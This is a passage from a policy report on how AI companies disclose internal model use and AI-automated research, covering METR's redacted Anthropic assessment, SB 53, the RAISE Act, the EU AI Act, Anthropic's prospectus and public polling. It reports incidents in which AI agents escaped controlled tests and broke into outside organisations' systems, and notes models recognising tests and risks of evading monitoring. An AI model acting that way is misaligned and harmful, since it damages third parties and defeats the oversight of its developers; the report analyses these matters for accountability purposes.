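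McCandlish defends the redactions on the grounds that the material is commercially sensitive and could speed up rivals. This is convincing for some of the evidence. If Anthropic published which training methods had improved most, or where it expected to run into limits, competitors would know where to invest. If they then sped up, the danger METR was asked to investigate would increase.

The same defence is weaker for broad totals. For example, a competitor would learn little about how to train a model from growth in the number of researchers, but readers could use that figure to judge whether hiring explains part of the acceleration. Anthropic's right to redact anything non-public is broader than McCandlish's argument requires.

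Outsiders also can't tell which of his two reasons explains a particular redaction. Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, and a company in that position would want to protect its methods even if it had no safety concerns. METR's published table of the evidence it could and couldn't discuss at least shows readers what kinds of information are missing.

To test METR's interpretation without revealing anything to competitors, a second technical team could read the full report under the same confidentiality rules and say whether it agrees. Mowshowitz instead supports a suggestion by the journalist Kelsey Piper that Congress subpoena Anthropic. Legislators could then see the evidence without the company's consent, but they would still need experts to interpret it.

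McCandlish also promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of how fast its models are improving and where it stands relative to its safety policy. That could fill some of the gaps, but Anthropic would again decide what to include.

### Who controls what evaluators publish

The November terms were one of several arrangements METR accepted in 2026. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed the risk of AI agents causing harm inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. In September, METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 before its release. The companies' control over the text differed considerably.

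| METR's work | Access | Company's control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| Review of Anthropic's February report (May) | Unpublished supporting material | Could redact sensitive information or veto the whole review; made no redactions |
| Frontier Risk Report (May) | Best internal models at four companies, including the reasoning they write before answering | Approved which non-public evidence METR could use in public |
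| Test of Claude Opus 5.5 (September) | Ten business days with the model, among other evidence | Could review and edit METR's draft; METR approved the final text |
| Assessment of acceleration (November) | Internal data and about 15 interviews over eleven weeks | Could redact anything non-public; METR could disclose that it had done so |

METR regarded the veto in the first review as part of a pilot and wanted future agreements to allow only redactions. The November terms improved on the September ones in that respect. They were also more transparent to readers, because METR could report that Anthropic had removed evidence, whereas readers can't detect an edit that both sides accept. METR could reach its own conclusions under both arrangements.

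For the Frontier Risk Report, METR first wrote a private report for each company. The companies then approved the non-public evidence METR could share, according to Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*. METR said that, except where it noted otherwise, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. METR's later experience at Anthropic was very different, perhaps because evidence about how a company speeds up its research is harder to separate from trade secrets.

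All four projects were temporary. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to embed evaluators inside the company and said they should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI agreed days later that assessors should have editorial independence. McCandlish stressed that METR's November assessment was separate from Amodei's commitment and had begun well before it.

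As late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were negotiating for strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people quoted by Reuters in The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. By 8 October, Anthropic appeared to have softened its position with some evaluators. It told Reuters that the description of strict control didn't fit all its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval over the full text of reports.

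Anthropic said that evaluators it had worked with before would control their own methods, conclusions and publications. With new firms, it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports while the two sides got used to working together. It had already named its first embedded evaluator, Faculty, which is part of the consultancy Accenture. Anthropic had promised that the programme would be free of editorial control, but if the rule for new firms applies to Faculty, it could block the programme's first reports.

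The companies have reason to worry about leaks, because an embedded evaluator might learn a great deal and later work for a competitor. According to Reuters, the safeguards under discussion included having company employees watch the evaluators work and barring evaluators from working at two AI companies at once. Monitoring could make employees less willing to speak frankly. The ban would make it harder to compare companies, and qualified evaluators are already scarce.

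When Reuters reported on the talks in October, Anthropic had chosen Faculty but was still working out what the evaluators could see and how they would report their findings. Those terms will matter more than having evaluators in the building. A permanent team that needs approval for every report could tell the public less than METR did after eleven weeks.

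## What laws and stock-market filings reveal about AI companies' internal use

METR saw inside Anthropic because the company invited it, and another developer could decline to do so. Laws can compel companies to report, but many AI rules take effect only when a company releases or sells a model, and companies use their most capable models internally first. Securities law provided another source of information in autumn 2026, when Anthropic disclosed to prospective share buyers that it had met its own threshold for AI-accelerated research.

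### Mythos Preview before its announcement

Anthropic's staff could use Claude Mythos Preview for at least six weeks before the company announced it in April 2026, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues. The researchers Anthropic polled in March about their productivity were therefore describing work with a model it hadn't yet announced.

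Most customers waited even longer. According to Tech Trenches, a programmer's blog, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote on X in October that the company had held Mythos back from February to June and had probably given up much of a several-month lead. Holding a model back makes it harder for criminals to misuse, but it also extends the time when hardly any outsiders can examine it. A cautious developer may therefore use a powerful model out of public view for longer than a reckless one.

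The models a company uses internally can also have fewer restrictions than the ones it sells. Kwon and Casper (2026) explain in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that developers often give their researchers "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request. An internal model may also be able to edit the company's code or start training runs. Tests of the version on sale don't show what the internal one could do with those permissions. In a 2025 survey by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, one developer said that outside safety tests took place after the model was already in broad use inside the company. One had no formal risk requirements for internal deployment.

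Kwon and Casper trace the legal problem to product regulation, which assumes that a company finishes a product, sells it and only then exposes people to its dangers. The rules for some other hazardous industries don't assume this. American nuclear plants have government inspectors on site, and drug companies must submit detailed trial plans before they start testing. An AI model that helps build its successor can also have large effects before anyone buys it.

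### What three sets of rules require

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act both explicitly mention internal use. Their main duties apply to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. In the European Union, the AI Act sets duties for general-purpose models, and a Code of Practice explains how developers can meet them. The Code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign it has to show that it complies in some other way.

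| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| **In force** | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025, with fines possible from August 2026 |
| **Is internal use covered?** | Yes, for catastrophic risks | Yes, for catastrophic risks | Partly, mainly through the developer's safety framework |
| **What the developer must report** | Summaries of its assessments of risk from internal use; serious incidents | Much the same | Its safety framework; a detailed report on each model it puts on the market; serious incidents |
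| **To whom** | The state's Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services | The European Commission's AI Office |
| **How often** | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule; incidents within 15 days | Every three months; incidents within 72 hours | When the framework changes or a model goes on sale; incidents within days |
| **What the public sees** | The developer's framework and its reports on released models; from 2027, anonymised information about incidents | The framework and reports on released models | Summaries, where they help to assess or reduce risks |

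Mythos Preview shows how California's rules work in practice. Under SB 53, a developer "deploys" a model when it makes it available to someone outside the company, and it must then publish a report. Anthropic therefore didn't have to publish anything about the model during its first weeks of internal use. It did have to cover risks from internal use in its confidential summaries, but these are quarterly, so a model can be used internally for six weeks and reach the public before the next one is due. The summaries are also exempt from the state's public records law. State officials may have known about Mythos Preview before the announcement, but outsiders can't find out whether they did.

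### Where the rules fall short

Kwon and Casper criticise both state laws for leaving key terms undefined, such as using a model "extensively" inside the company. This criticism applies only partly to SB 53. The law requires a company to review safeguards before it releases a model or uses it extensively itself, so a company could put off the review by deciding that a model used by two hundred researchers isn't in extensive use yet. But the quarterly summaries cover any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, whether or not that use is extensive.

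A more serious weakness is that the summaries describe risk rather than use. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk by its results, such as more than fifty deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars of damage, from one incident. A developer could truthfully report that its internal models were unlikely to cause such harm both when AI led 1% of its research and when AI led 26%, and officials would not learn of the change. The developer sends only a summary, without the test results behind it, and Kwon and Casper note that neither state has an independent way to check it. These limits are consistent with Toner and colleagues' finding that SB 53 does little to reveal indicators of research automation.

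Internal models also change more often than products do. A company that sells a model has to keep it fairly stable because customers build software on it. Staff can retrain an internal model on new data or connect it to more systems at any time. Neither state law defines which changes require a new disclosure before the next regular report. The EU requires a new assessment when a model's capabilities change materially, but the developer judges what is material.

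The European rules are the hardest to interpret. The AI Act covers systems that a company puts into service for its own use, but exempts those developed and used solely for scientific research. Kwon and Casper conclude that the law probably covers internal deployment, since this exemption is narrow. The Act's introductory notes are less clear. According to recital 97, the duties for general-purpose models shouldn't apply to purely internal processes that aren't essential to a product and don't affect anyone's rights, but the most powerful models, those with "systemic risk", should always be subject to the relevant duties. On balance this supports Kwon and Casper, but recitals only guide how courts read a law. Even if the law applies, the Code's most detailed document, the Model Report, is due when a developer puts a model on the market, so a model that a company only uses itself could go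 without one.

New York's law applies only within New York, so it might not cover a model used only by staff in San Francisco. But New York requires developers to register, which California doesn't, so its officials will have a list of the companies that should report to them. California protects certain employees who report dangers, while Kwon and Casper found no such protection in New York's act. That difference could matter more than the reporting schedule, because an employee may be the only person both able and willing to tell the state that a summary is misleading.

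A federal bill from September 2025, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would require models to be evaluated for scheming and loss of control, which are dangers of internal use as much as of release. But Kwon and Casper point out that the government could enforce it only after a company released the model. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six technology companies signed on 29 September 2026, covers internal controls and outside auditors, according to the Associated Press, but it is voluntary. Anthropic had argued in June, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, that disclosure laws like California's were no longer enough and that governments needed to play a larger role.

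### How Anthropic's prospectus changed

A company that wants to sell shares to the American public must file a registration statement with the SEC. The main part of the statement is the prospectus, which describes the business, its finances and its risks. Anthropic submitted a confidential draft on 1 June 2026, filed publicly on 26 October, and amended the filing on 2 and 10 November.

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares the passages about accelerating research in the three public versions. It also looks at the system card, or technical document, for Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November.

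| Date | Document | What Anthropic wrote |
|---|---|---|
| 26 October | Prospectus | It might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards |
| 2 November | First amendment | This had already happened in the past, and it "may imminently meet" its threshold |
| 9 November | System card for Mythos 5.2 | This model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain" |
| 10 November | Second amendment | It had determined that it had met the threshold |

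One of the last two entries is about a single model and the other is about the company's rate of progress, so they don't contradict each other. One of the two ways to meet the threshold in Anthropic's safety policy is to have a model that could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5.2 didn't seem close to that.

The other way to meet the threshold is a doubling in the pace of progress, which METR also assessed. AI must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even faster progress. The policy also applies if Anthropic expects a doubling but hasn't yet measured one. Suppose a developer now progresses 1.8 times as fast as it used to, mostly because of AI, and expects its next models to raise that to 2.3. It has met the threshold, even though none of its present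 models has brought about a doubling. Anthropic gave this kind of explanation on 10 November. It based its decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

Counting expectations makes sense because a model's test scores reflect research that people and AI finished months earlier, so a company that waited for the scores would take its precautions late. Anthropic admitted on 2 November that it had missed an acceleration before, which is a good reason to act on forecasts. But forecasts are even harder for outsiders to check than measurements, and someone who read only the system card would have thought that the threshold had not yet been reached. Zinner found no separate announcement of the decision in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

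METR's estimate that progress had roughly doubled, published on 5 November between the two amendments, may have prompted the change of wording. Questions from SEC staff may also have prompted it. National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1* explains that SEC staff often ask companies to support their claims or say more about risks, and that companies respond by revising the next version, although not every revision follows such a request. The SEC normally publishes this correspondence, but no earlier than twenty business days after it finishes reviewing a filing. Outsiders may therefore learn whether the SEC asked about the threshold, which is more than they can learn about most changes to a company's safety documents.

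### Why liability matters

Under the Securities Act of 1933, investors who lose money can sue a company if its registration statement contained an important false statement or left out something they needed to know to avoid being misled. They don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them. Directors and the banks that sell the shares can also be liable unless they show they took reasonable care, which gives them a reason to question doubtful claims before the company publishes the statement.

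Readers of a blog post about safety have no comparable protection. SB 53 forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but the penalty is at most $1 million per violation. Damages in a securities case can in principle reach the price that investors paid. Anthropic's offering brought in $81 billion, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press story published by WPXI.

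The law may also explain the amendment of 2 November. American courts have held that a company can mislead investors by describing something as a possibility when it has already happened. Anthropic warned in the first version that it might recognise an acceleration too late. If it knew that this had happened before, its lawyers had a strong reason to say so.

Liability doesn't guarantee that a prospectus is accurate, though. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries the standard notice that neither the SEC nor any other regulator has ruled on the document's accuracy. Investors are also more likely to sue over a danger that a company played down than over one it exaggerated, so lawyers tend to list every danger they can think of. Anthropic devoted about 80 of the 261 main pages of a draft to risks, according to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity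 of existential risk*. The words "may imminently meet" are therefore weak evidence on their own.

The statement that Anthropic has met the threshold is stronger evidence because it commits the company to something. Still, it rests on a forecast, and a court wouldn't normally treat an honest opinion as false just because it turned out wrong. Investors would probably have to show that Anthropic didn't believe its conclusion or left out facts that undermined it. It's also unclear whether the news put buyers off, since some investors would see a doubling of the pace of research as a reason to buy. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz interprets "closing the loop", or having AI improve AI, as the core of the business plan, and notes Anthropic's warning that it could lose to rivals if it doesn't achieve this.

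### What the prospectus still omits

Anthropic didn't say in the filing which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected from them or when. METR had seen forecasts for future models but couldn't describe them because Anthropic had redacted them. The public therefore has the filing's conclusion and some evidence about the past from METR, but little of the reasoning that connects them.

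The filing also didn't make clear what would happen next. Anthropic's policy sets out a plan, which it calls "eyes on everything", to record critical AI development work and use AI to look for threats from both staff and AI systems. On 10 November, the company wrote only that it was evaluating the implications of having met the threshold, so readers couldn't tell how much of the monitoring was already running.

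Financial disclosure is much more exact. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude's Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) says Anthropic reported $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all of it for computing and infrastructure. But the total doesn't show how much of the computing will run Claude for customers and how much will go to research, let alone to research done by AI. The draft that Hindustan Times described also gave no figure for safety spending.

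The difference comes from the rules for financial reporting. According to National Law Review, Anthropic's June accounts would have become too old on 13 November, so it had to add results up to the end of September if it wanted to sell shares after that date. Accountants and regulators have agreed over many decades on what counts as revenue and how recent the figures must be. No such agreement exists on research automation, so Anthropic could choose its own threshold, decide it had met it and describe the result in a few sentences.

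Anthropic itself doesn't know some of what outsiders want to know. In the draft, it conceded that its models may recognise when it is testing them, which limits how well it can assess their safety. A law requiring the company to publish every test result wouldn't solve that problem.

Companies also rarely publish a prospectus. Now that Anthropic is listed, it must file regular reports and update important risks in them, and its first annual report is due in early 2027. But it only has to report what matters to investors, which doesn't include every new internal model. The same applies to larger companies. If Google's researchers worked twice as fast with an unreleased model, the effect on the parent company's income might be too small or too distant to mention.

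### What outsiders can verify in Amodei's November essay

On 30 November, eleven days after the shares began trading, Amodei published a second essay on slowing AI down, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He called for legislation and described steps Anthropic had taken on its own. Three of his points concern the pace of research inside AI companies, and outsiders can check each to a different extent.

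Anthropic postponed the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage, in which a model learns from a huge collection of data. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that the company wanted to protect the model better against theft and improve its behaviour, and might wait longer if it wasn't satisfied by January. It had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and was moving more than a hundred others. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that smaller research projects continued, making up for only part of the delay.

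Tech Trenches objects that outsiders never saw the original date and won't see the training start, which is largely right. Satellite pictures and electricity use can show that a data centre is busy, but not whether it is pretraining a new model or answering customers. A late release of the next model would be consistent with the delay, but also with ordinary technical trouble.

Tech Trenches also found some support for the claim in the October prospectus. Among the risks to its business, Anthropic mentioned that it had recently decided to delay pretraining a new model by more than a month to protect the model against theft. This statement came before the essay, so the company didn't invent the delay for the essay, and it could be held liable if the statement was false. The essay carries some legal risk too, because fraud rules cover what the head of a listed company tells the market, but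 investors suing over the essay would have to prove intent or recklessness.

People often trust a promise more if keeping it means giving something up. Amodei called the delay substantial, since American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. There is no sign that the essay hurt Anthropic's share price, which rose by 15.9% that day. But the rise doesn't show what investors thought of the essay, because funds that track a stock index also had to buy the shares at the close.

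The second step is harder to check. After Anthropic finishes training a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using that model for research meant to make future models more capable. It may still use the model for safety and security work during that time. To verify this, an outsider would need to know when training ended, who used the model in the next two weeks, and for what. Anthropic normally publishes none of this, and Tech Trenches found nothing in the essay about anyone checking the wait or publishing a log.

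Even someone with the logs would have to decide how to classify work that helps both safety and capabilities teams, such as when a researcher uses the new model to fix a fault in software that both teams use. If Anthropic counted such work as capabilities work, as it did in its figures on computing power, an embedded evaluator could check a sample of the jobs. The wait is also short compared with the six weeks or more that Mythos Preview spent in internal use, although a short wait could be reasonable for an experiment.

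The third point is a proposed law that would make companies wait around 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next generation, and would let a government agency extend the wait. Outsiders can easily verify that Amodei proposed this, but not yet how hard Anthropic will push for it. Tech Trenches notes that he named no bill or sponsor. It also compares the essay with a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to congressional staff and that leaked in October. Under that draft, the government could have stopped a model only by going to a federal judge, and only over an imminent risk of mass casualties or more than a billion dollars of damage. The bill would also have overridden state rules on risk disclosure and incident reporting, while Amodei now wants federal law to be a minimum that states can exceed.

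A company may change its position in six weeks, and an Anthropic employee said soon after the leak that the company would revise the part about state laws. The best test will be the next bill Anthropic supports. If it contains the waiting period and leaves SB 53 in place, the essay was a fair guide to the company's lobbying.

The waiting period would also depend on another of Amodei's proposals. He wants companies to assess risks before they train a new frontier model and before they use it internally, not only before they sell it, as Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* also reports. No agency could tell whether companies had waited 60 days unless they had to report when training ends and internal use begins.

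### Proposals for compulsory reporting

Since companies can now choose what to publish about their research, several groups want governments to require a standard set of figures. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* (September 2026) proposes that frontier companies report how much of their research AI does, how fast AI is progressing, how they divide their research spending, and whether they use AI in high-stakes research decisions. It also recommends auditors based inside the companies. Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic are among its many authors, so the idea has some support inside the industry. OpenAI has also argued for compulsory reporting.

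A month later, *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, a paper by Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026) at the research organisation RAND, found that nobody in the industry systematically reports how much research AI has automated or how much computing goes to experiments that AI directs. Anthropic's 26% and its computing figures for one week in July are a start, but they aren't systematic reporting, because Anthropic chose the method and dates itself. The paper adds a measure that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic publishes, which is how much of a model's improvement comes from ideas that AI generated. This would be very informative, because it would distinguish AI that carries out people's plans from AI that makes its own. But it would be very hard to collect, since a researcher may not remember whether an idea came from a colleague, a paper or a conversation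 with Claude.

Maheshwari and colleagues want a developer to write a report whenever it starts using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally, arguing why this is safe. Under such a rule, the developer of Mythos Preview would have written a report when internal use began, regardless of when the next quarterly summary was due. These reports would complement regular company-wide figures. A report on one model can explain its permissions and safeguards, while company-wide figures can show that research is speeding up even if no single model seems to be responsible.

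**Security.** A detailed account of how a company monitors its models could help a thief or a dishonest employee get around the monitoring. Maheshwari and colleagues would therefore send information about insider threats mainly to regulators, in confidence. But security is also a reason to report. Sarma and colleagues warn that research agents have the same kind of access as trusted employees, and that someone who took control of one could subtly influence the models it helps to build. A government can't judge how well companies guard against this without knowing which agents have such access.

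**Trade secrets.** A compulsory rule would weaken part of the argument that Anthropic used to defend its redactions of METR's assessment. A company that is alone in publishing its figures may give competitors useful information and get none back, but if they all have to report the same totals, none is at a disadvantage. The argument still holds for information about methods, which could speed up the whole industry. A regulator could receive that information in confidence, but it would need staff who understand it and safeguards against leaks.

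Overlapping rules in California, New York and the EU could require companies to write three versions of the same report. Maheshwari and colleagues designed a single report to satisfy all three, and would mostly limit it to the most capable or riskiest internal model. The cost of writing it would be trivial for a company like Anthropic, which had $33.2 billion in revenue over nine months. Tech Trenches argues that regulation is a greater burden for a company still trying to reach the frontier. That is a better objection to a 90-day wait than to a report, because the wait could take up a large part of a newcomer's year. A revenue threshold like California's would also excuse the smallest developers.

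A company could also comply without revealing much. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic wrote a compliance framework for SB 53 separate from its own safety policy, and he doubts that any requirements for a risk report could keep a determined company from gaming it. A company may reasonably promise less where a mistake brings a fine, so a separate legal document isn't necessarily a sign of bad faith. But his doubt is justified for any report that consists mostly of a company's own arguments.

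Dates and quantities leave less room for this. Governments could begin by requiring a short confidential notice stating when a frontier model finished training, when staff began using it, and how many people and agents have access. Companies already know these facts, and disclosing them would not help a competitor build a model. Officials would learn about the next model like Mythos Preview within days, and they could use the notice as a starting point for checking the company's usage logs to see whether it had observed a waiting period.

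## How much of AI companies' internal use reaches public opinion

In a September 2026 Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 American adults, 69% said they had followed the news that major AI companies were calling for a slowdown (The Straits Times, *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*). The companies were worried partly because AI was taking over more of their own research. It is much less clear whether the public knows this, because pollsters hardly ever ask.

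### What pollsters ask

The regular American polls seem to have no questions about AI research done by AI, or about the models that companies use internally before release. Pollsters don't publicise every question, so they may have asked about either once, but a single poll wouldn't show whether awareness was rising.

Most survey questions are about AI that people encounter themselves. Pew Research Center (2026) asked 3,488 adults how they felt about "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life". In February, another Pew survey asked 5,119 adults about chatbots, smart devices and the effects they expected from AI. In March, Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) asked people which of eight activities they had used AI tools for, and 51% said they had researched topics they were curious about.

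Even Epoch AI, whose scale Anthropic used to calculate how much of its research Claude leads, asks the public only about their feelings and their own use. Epoch AI's *Polling on AI usage* (2026) presents the first wave of a monthly survey with Ipsos, which questioned 2,015 adults from 9 to 11 October. The survey defined "AI service" at the start as consumer products such as ChatGPT and Claude. This definition suits a survey of personal use, which people can describe fairly accurately, but the results can't show what they know about AI companies.

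Some survey questions cover AI companies without singling them out. Gallup (2026) found that 27% of Americans trust businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly, down from 31% in 2025. Respondents may have had different businesses in mind, such as a bank or OpenAI.

In June, the AI Policy Institute (2026), an advocacy group that favours AI regulation, came close to asking the public about unreleased models. Its pollsters described how government experts test the most advanced models for dangers such as cyberattacks and bioweapons before release. Because the pollsters explained this, the answers can show whether people approve of the tests, but not whether they already knew such models existed. The description also left out what a company's own staff do with a model before its release.

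In YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence*, people compared AI's likely abilities in ten years with those of professionals in several fields, including two close to automated research, creating software and conducting scientific research. On software, 44% expected AI to be better than people, 20% about equal and 19% worse. But these are forecasts about ability, and someone could know that Claude already writes most of Anthropic's code and still expect the best programmers to be human in ten years.

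In a poll described by The Argument, an online magazine, voters opposed banning automation in most industries. The exceptions were software engineering and manufacturing. Building an AI model is partly software engineering, but respondents were probably thinking of programmers' jobs.

Pollsters have also begun to ask about AI that acts on its own. In September, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reported that most of the 2,051 adults in its survey worried that AI models would act on their own and harm people. A larger share worried that people would use models to harm others. When Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked people to choose, 52% were more concerned about people using AI to do harm and 33% about autonomous agents. But someone can fear autonomous agents without knowing how widely AI companies already use them in their own research.

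Pollsters could easily ask whether people had heard, before the interview, that AI companies use AI to do much of the work on new models. Some respondents would say yes without having heard anything. Epoch AI puts an invented product in its lists to catch people who aren't paying attention, and nobody chose it in October. Pollsters could also ask about an invented news story. If 10% of people claimed to have heard it, a result of 40% for the real story would be weaker evidence that people had heard that one.

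Two academic surveys could track the answers over time. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) put its core questions to about 1,300 adults in February and March and again in June and July. The National AI Opinion Monitor, described in Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*, has run three times since October 2024. Annenberg's survey would be better for estimating how many people know about AI companies' internal use, because it recruits its panel by random sampling, while the Monitor fills quotas from an online sample and then adjusts the results.

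### What worries people about AI

When pollsters offer a list of dangers from AI, people worry most about hacking and jobs. In an ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll from October 2026, 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems and 65% saw a high risk of it eliminating many jobs (The Pulse of NH, *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*). Fewer saw a high risk of people losing the ability to make their own decisions (62%), greater economic inequality (54%) or human extinction (33%). In a May poll by CBS News (2026), 65% of 2,064 adults expected AI to reduce the number of jobs in the United States and 18% expected it to increase them.

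How the public ranks AI's dangers depends on which ones pollsters list. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes an early 2026 poll in which 29% chose higher electricity costs as their main concern, 24% chose blackouts and 21% chose job losses. Two of the answers concerned electricity, which made people more likely to choose it.

People who answer in their own words also talk mostly about everyday life. YouGov grouped open-ended answers into themes including the reliability of information and AI's effects on relationships and human skills. One man wanted users to control their data and to know when they were dealing with AI. For Slingshot Strategies' *Americans on AI, in their own words* (2026), 1,087 adults recorded spoken answers in March and April. They saw AI's potential and used it, but concern was widespread. In the Los Angeles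 Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota, said his main concern was job losses, including his own. He imagined self-driving trucks running on the motorway day and night.

Such answers show what people care about most, which is only indirectly related to what they know, so they don't establish that people haven't heard of automated research. Someone who has read about Anthropic's figures may well still mention their job first when a pollster asks how they feel about AI.

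University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026) concludes from its survey that Americans see generative AI as having little autonomy. Fewer than 30% thought such systems could operate in the public's best interest, and 24.5% thought they were transparent. These answers are weak evidence for that conclusion, because someone who believes AI acts on its own, but badly, would also say that it doesn't serve the public. If most people do regard AI as a passive tool, they would probably be surprised to learn how much research it does.

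Many people don't know the products of Anthropic, the company that has published most about automating its research. Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026) asked 1,690 adults which AI tools they had heard of. 90% had heard of ChatGPT, but only 51% had heard of Claude, even though the list named Anthropic beside it. Among people under 30, the figure for Claude was slightly higher, at 59%. Anthropic's IPO has probably made it better known since then.

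People can also fail to notice AI in the products they use. Some businesses told the Census Bureau that they didn't know whether they used AI, and a customer who sees only a shop's website or a bank's letters has even less information. People who say they have little contact with AI may therefore be counting only the AI they recognise.

### How internal incidents became news

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a controlled test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, according to OpenAI's technical report and Fortune's coverage. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI established only on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. It published its full report on 26 August, along with reports from METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

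The public learned of the break-in three days after it ended. OpenAI took seven days to trace it to its own agents, and the full account came 37 days later. OpenAI's role was public by 18 August at the latest, when Axios reported that the company would rewrite its safety rules because of the attack. So at most 29 days passed between OpenAI's discovery and public knowledge of its role. Some of that delay is easy to defend, because the company needed time to contain the agents and find out what they had done.

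Anthropic's case took longer to come out. According to Anadolu Agency, the company disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests that dated back to April. Three to four months had passed since the earliest test, but Anthropic did not know about the problem for all of that time. One of the models involved was for internal use only, and many readers may have learned from this incident that such models exist.

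OpenAI disclosed in late September that its agents had probed US government websites over the summer, according to the Associated Press. The delay was therefore weeks to months, depending on the incident. This time the disclosure had a visible consequence, as OpenAI paused training of its latest models within hours.

Hugging Face noticed the July attack because it was the victim, and it told the public before OpenAI knew what its agents had done. Automated research usually has no outside victim, so if agents double the number of experiments an AI company's researchers run, nobody outside has a damaged system to investigate or a reason to issue a statement. The incidents may also distort people's idea of internal use. Someone who followed all three stories would know that companies test powerful agents and sometimes lose control of them, but might not know how much ordinary research those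 agents do.

### Press coverage of automated research

In January 2026, Toner and colleagues described automated AI research as almost unheard of in many circles outside the industry. The topic has since reached mainstream news. On 19 September, two days after Anthropic published its figure of 26%, the Associated Press released an explainer for general readers, which ABC News ran as *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026). It covered that figure, OpenAI's "research intern" and the goal of an automated researcher by March 2028.

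The explainer also shows why the subject is hard to poll. Some companies use "recursive self-improvement" for any AI help in improving a model, while others reserve the term for a process without people. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, pointed out that developers have for years used earlier models to write code for later ones. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute was talking about the fully autonomous kind when he called it "probably the worst idea in the history of humanity". If a poll asked whether recursive self-improvement had begun, people who knew the same facts would answer yes if they used the broader definition and no if they used the narrower one.

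METR's assessment of Anthropic reached general news outlets on the day of its release. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) appeared in the national news section of a San Diego television station's website. The American radio programme Marketplace later discussed the findings with Rachel Steratore, one of the RAND researchers who had studied automated research. Anthropic's flotation brought further coverage of the dangers described in its prospectus, for example in Hindustan Times. By late November, anyone who followed the news could have come across the main facts without reading a technical report.

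It is hard to tell how many people saw the story. Scripps and KSL, in Utah, both ran Associated Press copy, so counting outlets would exaggerate how much independent reporting there was. A story on a website may also have few readers. The closest thing to a measure of the audience is the 69% who told Reuters/Ipsos that they had followed the calls for a slowdown. But people may exaggerate how closely they follow the news, and they can hear that executives want a slowdown without learning why. The poll also ended on 20 September, only three days after Anthropic published the 26% figure.

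### Why awareness may be low

Most people use chatbots and worry about their own jobs, but they never see an AI company's research. This is a plausible reason for low awareness of automated research, but it can't be the only one, since people have strong opinions about nuclear power stations they have never been inside. Using AI a lot doesn't seem to make up for the missing contact. The Future of Life Institute (2025) found that Americans who scored high on a test of AI knowledge wanted heavier regulation of advanced AI, while frequent users and self-described experts had views closer to those of low scorers. The institute campaigns on the issue, and its finding concerns attitudes to regulation rather than awareness. The link between personal contact and awareness of automated research remains conjecture.

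Late disclosure is well documented, both in the incidents and in the six weeks of internal use of Mythos Preview, but its effect on awareness is also conjecture. The detailed reports on Hugging Face came out more than six weeks after the break-in and still made the news. Delay probably matters more if companies hold back their best models for long periods. In interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), many AI researchers expected leading companies to do this, though they generally meant withholding models from the public, not necessarily from governments. If they are right, people will increasingly judge AI by weaker models than the ones companies use for research.

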